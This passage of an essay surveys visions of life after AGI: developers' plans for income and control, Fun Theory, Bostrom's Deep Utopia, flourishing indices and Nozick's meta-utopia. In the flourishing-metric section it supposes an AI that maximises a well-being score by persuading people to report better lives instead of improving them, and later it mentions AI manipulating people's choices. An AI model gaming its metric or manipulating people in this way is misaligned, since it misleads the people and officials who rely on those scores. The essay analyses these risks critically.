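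Suleyman is also the clearest of the developers about the standing of AI systems, which he says should always be subordinate to people. That answers one of the seven questions, at least for systems that have no interests of their own. He acknowledges that nobody he has met can say how to guarantee control of a system that keeps getting smarter. He proposes narrower systems partly to make that problem easier, but notes that companies with less cautious designs might move faster.

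### What people would live on

The economists Trammell and Ho point out in an essay for the research group Epoch AI that even if many good jobs remain after AGI, the owners of capital may receive a much larger share of all income. Anyone who promises abundance for all therefore needs a way to pass income or ownership to people who have neither wages nor capital.

Altman once had a detailed plan, the American Equity Fund, which he proposed in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large companies would give shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value to the fund, and landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. The fund would distribute money and shares to every adult citizen. He estimated that each would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade.

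That figure understates the long-run importance of the shares. If citizens kept all of them, they would own about 22 per cent of the taxed companies after ten years, and half after 27. If the shares carried votes, they would give citizens some power over the companies as well as an income, but citizens who sold their shares to pay the rent would lose both.

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with policy proposals for an age of superintelligence. According to The Decoder, the main ones were a public wealth fund, higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, taxes on corporate earnings from AI, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The company also wants governments to treat access to AI as a basic need, like literacy or electricity.

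Tech Policy Press criticised the fund's mechanism as vague, and Altman's 2021 plan was more specific. On the web page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites people to refine or reject them. That is a reasonable way to start a debate, but it makes OpenAI's current position hard to determine.

DeepMind's economists have compared the options more systematically. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) assesses eleven policies by how much they would improve people's welfare, how much agency and democratic power they would leave people, how well they would work in different futures, and how feasible they are. A longer DeepMind paper of the same name covers 24 measures, in scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour, and recommends starting with a negative income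 tax.

Under such a tax, people who earn less than a threshold receive money from the state instead of paying it. If the threshold is $40,000 and the rate is 50 per cent, someone with no income gets half the shortfall, or $20,000. Someone who earns $20,000 gets another $10,000, and so is still better off working. If jobs disappeared, more people would receive the full amount, and the scheme would gradually become a basic income without a new law. This helps explain why it appeals to people who don't know how much work AI will replace. Recipients would still depend on a legislature that could lower the rate, and the scheme would not give them any assets.

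Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and humanoid robots, has said since 2023 that AI will bring a "universal high income", rather than just a basic one, and that work will become optional. He has not explained who would pay this income or what would oblige them to.

Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, criticises others in the industry who would have a central AI system do all the valuable work while humanity lives "on a dole of its output". In Meta's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he proposes giving everyone their own superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals, probably through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. But he doesn't explain how people would earn a living. If companies can buy the same intelligence and run it without also paying a person's wages, they will have little reason to hire people who own one.

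### Who would own the systems, and who could refuse

Control of the AI is a separate matter from income, and the developers have said less about it.

| Vision | Who owns or controls the systems | What people live on | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Private companies that cooperate closely with democratic governments | Unsettled; basic income as a small part | Individuals may decline the technology; rival states would find it costly |
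| Altman and OpenAI | Companies, with citizens holding a stake | Wages while they last, plus income from a public fund | Voters, through the democratic process |
| Jacobs and Imas | Not the subject of their policies | Wages and public support | Voters; agency is one of their criteria |
| Meta | Meta runs the infrastructure and each user directs an assistant | Not stated | Each user, for that user's own assistant |
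| Suleyman | Humans, without saying which | Not stated | Not stated |
| Musk | Not stated | A "universal high income" | Not stated |

Zuckerberg offers individuals the most say over how they use AI, but how much they would have depends on whether Meta publishes its models, which he doesn't settle. If it does, people with the right hardware could run their own copies, and Meta couldn't take them away. Otherwise, every user's superintelligence runs on Meta's computers and on Meta's terms. He writes that the company will have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". There are good safety reasons for that caution, but the more Meta keeps closed, the more personal empowerment depends on Meta. Giving a superintelligence to each of two users with opposite aims, such as a landlord and a tenant, also doesn't settle which of them the law should favour.

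Amodei sees individuals' refusal to use AI partly as a problem, because he fears that people who reject AI-based medicine or advice could fall further behind and form an underclass. He doesn't think it right to coerce them, and expects most to come round, as people usually have with new technology. But his vision includes little for those who want to live without AI.

In July 2026, Hassabis called for an outside standards body for the most advanced AI systems, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. Its effect would depend on its powers. If it could stop companies from releasing models, it would give the public a way to block a model's release, provided the public had some say in who ran it, but if companies could ignore its findings, it could only warn people.

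### Whether benefits add up to a social order

A critic could accept that AI will deliver all the cures and energy developers describe and still ask what kind of society people would live in. These benefits would remove some causes of conflict, and Hassabis's example of water is a fair one. But people also fight over rank, territory and religion, and positional goods would stay scarce. Even if AI tutors taught every child superbly, a university with two thousand places would still turn away almost everyone who applied. People who lost such contests might resent the winners throughout their very long lives, despite being healthy and well paid.

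The more serious gap concerns power. A dictator could pursue most of Amodei's goals for health and energy without giving up any power, since he too benefits from healthy subjects and cheap electricity. Amodei recognizes this, which is why he writes that people will have to fight for democracy. The other developers mostly leave questions of power to existing institutions, even though they expect AI to change almost everything else. When they propose new institutions, such as OpenAI's wealth fund, they focus far more on sharing money than on who can overrule the people in charge of the AI.

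Amodei replies that people can agree on concrete benefits, and that this leads them to agree on more than it might seem. Hardly anyone thinks a child should die of a preventable disease. He argues that it is a short step from there to thinking that every child has the same right to be cured, and that people should cooperate to make this happen. Similar intuitions about fairness and autonomy lead to the rule of law and democracy. He suspects that many different attempts to imagine a good world would arrive at roughly this one.

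History supports the first part of this. The United States and the Soviet Union both contributed heavily to the campaign that eradicated smallpox, while each had nuclear missiles aimed at the other. They could do so without agreeing about property or elections. The campaign is poor evidence for the second part, because the two governments were no closer to agreeing on how to run a country after it succeeded.

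The later steps also need premises that many people reject. A monarchist can believe that every child deserves medicine and that courts should treat all subjects alike, yet see no reason to hold elections. Amodei's own list includes not only widely shared goals like curing sick children but also screening embryos for mental illness, which he admits will be controversial.

Under Amodei's entente, the coalition would offer the benefits to other countries in exchange for political support. If those benefits include new medicines, a sick child's chance of getting them would depend partly on whether the child's government had accepted the coalition's terms. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's argument, which rests on an equal right to be cured.

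## Descriptions of the good life itself

An electric bicycle would already get Amodei to the top of his mountain sooner, and advanced medicine might one day make him a better rider overnight, without any training. Several philosophers, novelists and AI researchers have asked what people would still have reason to do in such a world. They have written far more than the AI companies about the first of the seven questions, what an ordinary life is like.

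### Fun Theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, took up the subject, which he called Fun Theory, in a series of essays in December 2008 and January 2009. He wanted to answer critics of longer lifespans, and sometimes of progress in general, who had often argued that people in a perfected world would be bored forever. According to *Fun Theory*, a wiki entry on the series, he also worried that people would lose the will to work for a future if nobody could imagine wanting to live in it.

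Yudkowsky thinks many descriptions of paradise fail because writers picture the moment when people hear the good news. A tired peasant would be delighted to learn that he never had to work again, but two months later he might be miserable. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), which summarises Yudkowsky's Fun Theory series, tells writers to picture a typical day for someone who has been getting used to utopia for a while.

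A person with no problems may have nothing to do that seems worth doing. Yudkowsky compares life to a video game, which isn't always better when it's easier. He would remove dull work to make room for better challenges, rather than eliminate effort.

He adds several other requirements. People need novelty, preferably of a kind that teaches them something. As people get smarter, they get bored sooner but can also take on problems they couldn't understand before, so their intelligence should grow just fast enough for them to absorb what they have already lived through. Their choices should have lasting consequences, because a series of excellent video games doesn't make a life story. Each life should keep getting better, partly in surprising ways. People should also do things by their own strength, as hunter-gatherers did when they whittled their own flutes and played their own music.

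Two of the requirements concern what other people and machines should not do. Yudkowsky argues that an easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who never takes the easy way. People also dislike being overshadowed by vastly superior minds. He would either keep superintelligences out of people's everyday affairs or change human emotions so that nobody minded, though he is wary of the second option.

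These requirements rest on Yudkowsky's reading of human nature and his experience of what makes stories work, not on studies of how people live. They suit an ambitious person better than a contented one. Someone could also object that a mind that never got bored wouldn't need novelty. Yudkowsky wants to keep boredom, which he considers nearly as important as sympathy, because it drives people to look for better things. Much of the later argument depends on whether our dislike of an easy life is evidence of what is good or a quirk that technology could remove.

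Fun Theory also leaves a political problem unsolved. Yudkowsky doesn't want an AI to steer individual lives, so he suggests that the world could run on stable rules that are the same for everyone. Much would then depend on the first choice of rules, and he doesn't explain how people would correct a bad one. He ends the summary by leaving the task of meeting all the requirements at once "as an exercise to the reader".

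### Bostrom's letter and the solved world

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is written as a message from the reader's possible future self. The letter-writer urges the reader to defeat ageing and the other causes of death, expand the mind, and raise well-being. Expanding the mind means gaining new capacities as well as more of the old ones. A world without music would be poorer, and we may lack the faculties for other things as good as music.

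The letter-writer can't describe the resulting life, and says that our best moments resemble it no more than the word "sun" in yellow ink resembles the sun. He offers no blueprint, and advises readers to "go easy on your paradise-engineering" until they are wise enough to do it well. He also says that utopia is not a form of social organisation, so the letter contains almost nothing about income, power or stability. He argues, beautifully in places, that far better lives are possible, but gives the reader no way to check this.

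In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people in a utopia would do all day. In a post-scarcity world, everyone has plenty of goods, though some people may still have to work to produce them. In a "solved world", a term from Bostrom's web page for the book, nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, and people can reshape human nature itself.

The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. One, shallow redundancy, is the loss of jobs. Bostrom thinks a good leisure culture could deal with it by teaching people to enjoy conversation, sport, nature, art and games. He cites historical groups that lived well without employment.

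Deep redundancy also affects the things people do for themselves. Someone without a job can still go to the gym to get fit, but she wouldn't need to if tiny robots conditioned her body while she slept. She also wouldn't need to study if an AI could edit the knowledge into her brain. Daniel S. Smith points out in a Times of Israel blog post that even Bill Gates, who has no need to work, still has to brush his teeth. In a solved world, technology would do that for him too.

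Bostrom offers what The Independent calls "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure, which is good whether or not it serves a purpose. The second is the quality of experience, since people with enhanced minds could appreciate beauty or quantum physics far more deeply. The third is activities people do for their own sake.

The fourth is artificial purpose, which means taking on a goal for the sake of pursuing it. Nobody needs to climb Everest, but someone who decides to climb it on foot will have plenty to do. The last is "sociocultural entanglement", or purposes that come from other people and from traditions. If your friend wants a scarf that you knitted yourself, only you can supply it, even if a machine could knit a better one. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes a related idea, the "gift of purpose", in which a friend gives you a purpose by asking for something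 that you must do in person.

A life could have all this and still lack meaning. Hammerton notes that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which redundant people couldn't do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. He develops a theory of meaning that allows this, but doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Hammerton also points out that Bostrom never explains how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning, so readers can't tell whether the exchange is worth it.

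Bostrom sets a minimum for life in a solved world. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, a person who could find nothing else to do could at least live in perfect bliss, because there would be a safe way to provide it. This is reassuring only if bliss without achievement is a good life, which is the point in dispute.

The Bayesian Investor blog's review, *Deep Utopia* (2024), objects that Bostrom's book tries to satisfy the values of present-day Western academics, although someone who lived for millions of years would probably feel quite differently about purpose. Some Eastern cultures already discourage attachment to purpose. A reviewer quoted in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, complains that the book surveys every possible answer instead of making specific predictions.

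### One day, judged twice

In a solved world, a woman named Marta might wake with clean teeth and a heart as fit as a runner's, without having brushed or exercised. She spends the morning learning Portuguese from a book, though a brain edit could make her fluent by lunch. In the afternoon she sails a boat she built herself in a race that an AI has designed to give her an even chance of winning. Then she cooks for her brother, who asked for her fish stew, and they quarrel about their father. Before bed she adjusts her mood slightly upward.

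| Part of the day | Fun Theory | *Deep Utopia* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean teeth, strong heart | Good riddance to the chore, but she should gain strength by her own efforts | Both tasks are redundant, so she needs other reasons to act |
| Portuguese from a book | Worth doing, but the standing offer of the edit makes it feel less real | Worth doing if she enjoys learning or has chosen the rule |
| The boat and the race | Building the boat is excellent; the arranged race is a game with no lasting stakes | A good example of artificial purpose |
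| Dinner and the quarrel | Among the best parts, because other minds are so complicated | Among the best parts, because her brother wants her stew and not a better one |
| The mood adjustment | Risky; change surroundings before minds | Acceptable, since pleasure is good in itself |

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's accounts agree about dinner but disagree most about the race, because an AI has set its difficulty. For Bostrom, the AI is doing Marta a service, like someone who sets a good crossword. Yudkowsky doesn't want more powerful beings to arrange people's lives, and he would rather the weather and the other sailors determined how hard the race was.

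Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagree about shortcuts, and chess offers some evidence for each side. Computers have been able to beat the world champion since the late 1990s, and huge numbers of people still play for pleasure. That supports Bostrom, because the players enjoy effort that has no practical use. But tournaments ban phones, and chess websites close the accounts of players who consult a computer. Players enjoy the struggle partly because they have agreed to exclude computer help, as Yudkowsky would advise.

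Marta can't make an agreement like that alone. If her classmates take the edit, she will be the only one in the café who can't follow the jokes. Her town could forbid the edit for everyone, but then somebody needs the power to enforce the ban against people who want the edit, even though the original question was how to spend a morning.

### Ending suffering

Marta's adjustment is mild compared with the British philosopher David Pearce's proposal in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) to end suffering in all sentient life, including animals, through genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes him as calling this "technically feasible" and "ethically mandatory".

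Pearce argues that pain evolved because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, not because it was good for them. He would replace it with "gradients of bliss", in which people are always happy but happier in some situations than in others. Someone who touched a hot stove would feel a drop from wonderful to merely pleasant and pull her hand away. People would therefore still have preferences and reasons to act, unlike someone whose pleasure never varied.

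The most practical objection is that pain protects us. People born without it have to keep checking themselves for cuts and burns. Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher whose case doctors published in 2019, feels almost no pain and very little anxiety, and has sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Even so, she has lived a cheerful and fairly ordinary life into her seventies. Her case suggests a person can do well with very little suffering, but she has lived among people who could feel pain and warn her.

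George Orwell raised a different objection in 1943. He suggested that people can imagine happiness only as a contrast or a relief, as when a poor family enjoys a roast goose because they are usually hungry. In *Serious Stories*, one of the Fun Theory essays, Yudkowsky replies that he has never heard of people who cannot feel physical pain finding a shortage of pleasure unbearable. That is some evidence against Orwell, though such people can usually still feel grief and disappointment.

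Yudkowsky thinks Pearce's plan is probably feasible but prefers a "path of courage". He would make people stronger and remove pain that destroys them, such as torture and endless drudgery, but he would leave broken legs and broken hearts. Many readers will share the intuition that some pain should remain. If a father felt only slightly less blissful after his daughter's death, we might think he hadn't loved her. Yudkowsky admits, though, that he may just be choosing the smaller change. A child who grew up in his world might think heartbreak should be eradicated, as smallpox was.

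Pearce's plan would also make it harder to correct mistakes. Many reforms began with people who found their situation unbearable. Slightly reduced bliss might carry the same information as suffering, but it is unlikely to move people to protest. The changes would also be heritable, so the next generation would know nothing else. The narrator of Bostrom's letter also wants to end suffering, but warns people to be careful about which emotions they remove, because each has a function.

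### Why readers dislike utopias

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote descriptions of several utopias and polled people to see whether any had broad appeal. His *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) recounts that when he discussed this work, people mostly wanted to know why anyone would do it, and associated utopia with totalitarianism. He was surprised that economists have a large literature on auctions while hardly anyone seriously debates where society should go in the long run.

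Karnofsky thinks descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict and difficulty, homogeneous because describing one way of life seems to prescribe it for everybody, and alien because they lack the particular people and places that readers love. Robert Nozick's framework of many communities partly addresses the problem of homogeneity.

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky treats the last of these as a sign of honesty. He argues that a much better future would disturb us because it was better. Elsewhere he gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who would find parts of our world delightful and others horrifying, including some we regard as moral progress. If Yudkowsky is right, a poll can show which utopias would attract supporters today but not which would be good to live in. Polls may not even show what people want for themselves. Karnofsky's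 *Utopia Links* quotes a post from Hanson's blog arguing that people praise peace and fraternity to look good, and that their allegiance to such ideals is "paper thin".

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, tried to avoid the problem by listing ways the future could be better instead of describing a society. His essay "Characterising utopia" (2020) groups them under individual lives, relationships, and humanity as a whole. He acknowledges that they don't form a single story, and he prefers it that way because he thinks grand narratives are seductive and more likely to miss the point.

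Ngo gives relationships much more space than Yudkowsky or Bostrom does. He observes that most people put relationships first when they say what makes their lives meaningful, yet writers about transformed futures usually concentrate on health, intelligence and pleasure. He imagines societies that try as hard to end loneliness as ours have tried to solve engineering problems. He also warns that wealth can make this harder, because people who don't need each other for necessities can become more isolated and spend more time competing for status. One remedy he suggests is many different standards of success, so that nobody comes last in all of them.

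Ngo is also unusually open about what he doesn't know. He lists changes that might be good or bad, including the loss of privacy, merging minds, designing children and letting humanity's values drift. Leaving these questions open keeps him from sounding as if he wants to impose one future on everyone, but it also means he doesn't say which of these changes a good future would include. He wants both strong shared traditions and freedom to live in radically different ways, and acknowledges that the two may conflict.

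### What novels supply

A novelist has to combine these parts, because the characters live with all of them at once. The best-known attempt is the Culture, a society invented by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks for a series of novels that began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 (Strange Horizons, 2014). Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Jeff Bezos have all said they like Banks's fiction, according to Boucher and McAvan (2026) in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*.

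The Culture has no money or shortages. Its people live for about four hundred years in perfect health, with glands that release drugs on command. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and cities. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless". It satisfies that urge by interfering, with good intentions, in less advanced civilisations.

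*The Player of Games* (1988) shows what this means for one person. Gurgeh, one of the Culture's greatest game-players, is famous, comfortable and bored. A drone tempts him to cheat in a match and then blackmails him into travelling to a cruel empire that chooses its rulers through an enormous game. He plays better than he ever has, and the empire falls. The Culture's own agents turn out to have arranged all of this, including the blackmail.

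Gurgeh does very well on Bostrom's list. He gets a purpose, intense experience and stakes that are real for millions of people, but he is a pawn by Yudkowsky's standards. Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) argues that the Minds take over the role of main character, and that people can't get a destiny from small jobs that any Mind could do better. Unlike either list, the novel gets readers to want Gurgeh to win for several hundred pages before they find out who set up the game. They can then ask whether they would rather he had stayed at home.

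But fiction also distorts, because a plot needs trouble. Banks sets most of his stories at the Culture's edges, among spies and wars, so readers see much less of ordinary life in the Culture. The New Atlantis' *Ambiguous Utopia* notes a gap between how nice Banks says the Culture is and the hidden cruelties in the novels. Readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same books. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* argues that the Minds' control is absolute and that the citizens are trapped without realising it.

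Ngo's short story "The Gentle Romance" (2024) is about how a person might come to want a strange future. It starts with a man who wears augmented-reality glasses but leaves their AI assistant switched off, because he hates the idea of being watched and judged. He gives in, finds that it helps, and keeps accepting changes until his mind is no longer recognisably human. Each change looks reasonable and even tender on its own, but he would surely have refused the last stage if someone had offered it at the beginning.

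That makes the story a good answer to Karnofsky's complaint that utopias sound alien. It should also make readers uneasy, because reasonable steps can lead a person somewhere terrible too, and by the time the man gives his approval, the steps have changed him.

### Flourishing as a target

Some researchers would rather measure how well people's lives are going and use the results to guide decisions. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that prices and output could become poor guides to welfare once AI does most cognitive work. A free AI doctor might save thousands of lives and add almost nothing to measured output. Preference satisfaction could also be a poor guide, because an AI system can create the wants it then satisfies.

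Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose scoring six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would combine surveys with other data, such as health and employment records. Each score gets a weight, the weights sum to one, and the weighted scores add up to a total, F. The "return on flourishing" of a policy or an AI system is the change in F divided by the resources it used, C:

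RoF = (F after − F before) / C

They also suggest including flourishing (F) in the objective of AI systems. A system would maximise R = αΠ + βF, where Π is profit, engagement or output, and α and β are weights. As AI made goods abundant, β would approach 1 and flourishing would become the main objective.

The standard worry about such schemes is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to stop being reliable when people make it a target. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some reportedly left patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock started later, which improved the figures without shortening the wait.

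An overall score can also hide a loss. Suppose a town scores 6 out of 10 on all six measures, with equal weights, and then everyone gets an AI companion. Physical and financial well-being rise to 8 and emotional well-being to 9. Relational well-being falls to 2 because people stop seeing their friends, spiritual well-being falls to 5, and the planetary score stays at 6. The average rises from 6 to 6.3, so the companions count as a success.

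Ruan and colleagues anticipate this. They would approve a system only if no important score fell below an agreed threshold, no affected group suffered an unacceptable loss, and the result still held when the scores were weighted or measured differently. The system would also have to do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. In their invented example, a company uses AI to raise output by 15 per cent and cut errors by 12 per cent, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. The project fails the test, and the company has to redesign it.

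Another protection is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. They cite an existing benchmark for AI models that uses a geometric mean, which for six scores is the sixth root of their product. In the town with the companions, the geometric mean falls from 6 to 5.7, so it reflects a loss that the average did not.

Neither protection works if the scores are wrong. Suppose the companions also persuade people that their relationships have never been better, and the town reports 9 for relational well-being instead of 2. The geometric mean then rises to 7.3 and every score clears its threshold. An AI that maximises F has a reason to do this whenever changing people's answers is easier than improving their lives. Data on behaviour would help, but a capable system could influence behaviour too, for instance by nudging people to join clubs they don't enjoy.

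Ruan and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested their framework in the field, and that their measure shouldn't serve on its own as a single number for an AI to maximise. The second point is hard to reconcile with their formula for R, which is such a number. Their proposal to use the scores as an early warning is more convincing. If loneliness rises after companies release a new kind of AI companion, officials can investigate, and the companion is less likely to distort the figures if its own objective doesn't depend on them.

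Even accurate scores would not settle the earlier disagreements. Pearce's engineered population would score near the maximum on emotional well-being, and so would people in Bostrom's state of safe, perfect bliss. Yudkowsky would also ask what they had done that day by their own strength and with lasting consequences. Someone has to decide whether the index should include that, and how much weight to give it. Ruan and colleagues would leave the weights to public deliberation, but the AI systems being assessed could take part and be very persuasive.

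## Many societies side by side, and how they would share resources

People wouldn't have to agree on those weights if those who wanted different lives could live in different places. Marta's town could ban the brain edit, the next town could offer it free, and anyone who disliked the rule in one could move to the other. Robert Nozick built a theory of utopia on this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. Nozick used the term "meta-utopia" for a framework in which many different communities coexist and people can choose among them.

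### Nozick's framework

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like and fill it with people, but they can also create worlds and leave yours for one of them. You couldn't exploit everyone as an absolute monarch, because your subjects would move to a copy of your world without you. A world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that they would rather join. He reasons that because any number of worlds would compete for each person, people could demand roughly what their presence is worth to a world's other members.

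Real people can't create their neighbours, and moving costs money. Communities can attack one another, and some keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick still thinks a wide range of communities would let more people live roughly as they wish than any single society could. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and several dozen others, and asks the reader to describe the one society that would be best for all of them.

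Even if such a society existed, he doubts that anyone could design it in advance, because people and their relationships are too complicated. He would rather find good societies by filtering, in which people try out communities and then leave or change the ones they dislike. Some communities lose their members, while others grow and other people copy them.

The communities needn't be liberal. A commune may refuse to let a member opt out of sharing, and a religious town may restrict which books people read, although Nozick's state could do neither. He justifies the difference partly by saying that people in a small community can't avoid one another's behaviour, while citizens of a nation mostly can.

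Ramsahoye writes in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (2026) that meta-utopia has arguably become the nearest thing to a consensus about a good future among people who write about AI alignment and related subjects. It appeals to them because they fear that whoever controls a superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself, could impose one set of values on everyone, and Nozick's framework forbids that however good the values are. People with rival visions can also agree on it. Nozick notes that the framework can be supported by utopians who are content for their own kind of community to exist alongside others, and by those who hope to win everyone over by persuasion, so only those who would use force have to oppose it.

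AI might also make it easier to found new communities. Existing states own nearly all habitable land, so a group that dislikes every country has almost nowhere to start a new one. Cheap machine labour could build towns in places where few people can live now, and eventually in space.

Nozick leaves ordinary life up to each community, so much depends on who holds power and what keeps the framework in place, but he says little about either. His central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle their disputes and enforce the right to leave. He leaves the problem of controlling that authority to the existing literature on federalism and checks and balances, which is about governments that need soldiers and taxpayers.

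### Gardens, walls and borders

Robin Hanson divides the design of a utopia into three parts. In *Utopia's Garden, World, and Wall* (2020), he imagines a human quarter in a city full of aliens, who keep the peace but are too strange to trust. The "garden" is life inside the quarter, the "world" is the city's wider politics, and the "wall" is the set of rules for dealing with outsiders.

Hanson thinks each utopia will have to learn mostly by itself how to run its internal affairs, but that very different utopias could use similar safeguards in dealing with outsiders. He suggests paying outsiders for results. A town that doesn't understand foreign medicine could pay a foreign doctor only when patients recover, without judging her theories or sharing her values. This could work with AI systems much more capable than the people who hire them, as long as people can recognise a good result. It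 would fail if a treatment made patients feel better while slowly making them more compliant.

Ramsahoye turns Hanson's scheme into a map of possible futures with two dimensions. The first is cultural integrity, meaning how well a society passes on its way of life to children and newcomers. The second is how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
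|---|---|---|
| **Cultures keep their character** | Sealed societies that nobody can leave ("meta-dystopian enclosure") | Many distinct societies that exchange people and ideas ("meta-utopian uplift") |
| **Cultures lose their character** | Stagnation everywhere, with no outside influence to end it ("cultural collapse") | One culture absorbs the rest ("mono-cultural takeover") |

Only the top right cell is a good outcome, and societies may find it hard to stay there. A society that fears takeover will want to screen newcomers and filter what its members read, but those measures also trap members and keep out moral criticism. In one subsection, Aaron Aggarwal calls this the symmetry problem and concludes that a good outcome depends on whether defences can be selective. Nobody yet knows if they can. A selective filter has to tell manipulative messages from honest ones, and a government that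 wants to silence its critics will say their messages are manipulative.

The map works less well for a world where cultures differ in strength. A culture that takes over the others probably has very high integrity, and it wins because theirs is lower. Average integrity across the civilisation could therefore look healthy while one culture was absorbing the rest.

Ramsahoye's remedy is something like a democratic world federation, with AI representatives to argue for each culture. The federation would try to keep expansionist cultures from spreading and, if that failed, exclude or even eliminate them. This goes far beyond Nozick's minimal state. Missionary religions are also expansionist, so someone would have to decide whether their preaching counted as persuasion or attack.

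### Who protects the right to leave

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a similar world of many small societies in his 2014 essay "Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism". *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* explains that a global body called UniGov can override any of these societies, but only to ensure that the society's members are free to leave.

Governments have recognised such a right on paper since 1948, when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration gives everyone the right to leave any country. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop more from leaving. Western governments condemned the wall but wouldn't risk a war to remove it.

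To do better, UniGov would have to be much stronger than any society it might need to confront, including one with its own superintelligence. But then nothing outside UniGov could stop it from exceeding its mandate, and nobody could leave its jurisdiction. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* compares this problem to that of the ordinary state in liberal theory and says it is probably not fatal, though it is harder to manage when some parties are vastly more capable than others. One partial solution is to make UniGov's rules like a constitution that people can amend only with very broad agreement.

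The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would have no central state. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports his objection that even a minimal state has to collect taxes, which might destroy communities that produce little surplus. But under anarchy, a weak person's ability to leave a community would depend on the goodwill of whoever had the best AI, which seems worse.

Some writers hope instead for technology that makes defence much easier than attack, so that small societies could resist conquest without a powerful protector. But a society that imprisoned its own members could use the same defences against anyone who came to free them.

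Leaving also requires another society that will admit the person. The Universal Declaration doesn't oblige any other country to let emigrants in, and Nozick's communities may turn applicants away.

People who leave a society also need something to live on. A Hutterite colony in Canada, a religious farming community that holds all property in common, expelled members after they joined another church. They asked for a share of the colony's assets, but in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing because they had agreed to the colony's rules when they joined.

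Nozick acknowledges that it is hard to say what someone who leaves a community may take with her, particularly if the community paid for her education. He suggests that people could negotiate compensation in advance, in case the community changes character after they have spent half their lives there. That helps those who join as adults and bargain well. But if AI does most of the work, someone who leaves with no property can't count on finding a job. A guaranteed income that she could take anywhere would make her right to leave much more useful, but Nozick rejects the taxes that would pay for it.

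### Children, and minds made to stay

Children don't choose the community they grow up in. Nozick says they must somehow learn about the alternatives, and admits that their parents may object. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, worried about a child who might want to be a pianist or an astronaut.

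A libertarian blog post, *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, argues that compulsory schooling would rarely be necessary, because an isolated community has to trade for medicine and other goods. Its members therefore need skills they can sell, and they learn about the outside world by selling them. If parents still neglected a child's education, the child could sue them or the community's leaders after reaching adulthood.

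The argument from trade is reasonable today but would become much weaker with advanced AI. A community whose machines grew its food and treated its illnesses would not need to sell anything, so it would lose little by keeping its children ignorant. The lawsuit might still deter some parents, but it comes after the childhood is over, and a young woman who has never heard of universities is unlikely to sue for having missed one. The post suggests that a relative might sue for her, which would help if she has relatives outside the community.

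Digital minds make the problem more extreme, because their makers could design them never to want to leave. In Nozick's thought experiment, a creator could imagine people who wanted nothing more than to live in his world, even as abject slaves, and so would never leave. Nozick ruled this out by forbidding creators to give people features that, as far as the creators knew, would lead to such a wish.

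Enforcing the condition outside a thought experiment would require UniGov to inspect the design of new minds in every society, so its mandate would no longer be narrow. A strict version might also forbid systems that want to serve their users, a common goal of AI developers, if such systems turn out to have interests of their own. A weaker version could require only that a mind be able to learn about other ways of living and change its preferences. We ask roughly the same of parents, who also shape what their children want.

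### Whether the societies would stay different

*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* predicts that free movement would make communities fall apart, since anyone facing a quarrel or a punishment could leave and start another, until most had one or two members. The prediction underestimates how much people value company. Amish adults are free to leave, but most young people who grow up Amish choose to join the church.

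Convergence seems a more serious danger. A few societies might attract nearly everyone because they are richer or better at recruiting, or because their ideas spread faster. Nozick would accept a single way of life if everybody freely chose it, and so would most liberals, who object to domination, not agreement. But an AI that knows each listener's weaknesses could manipulate people while they believe they are making up their own minds, a kind of propaganda that worries Ramsahoye.

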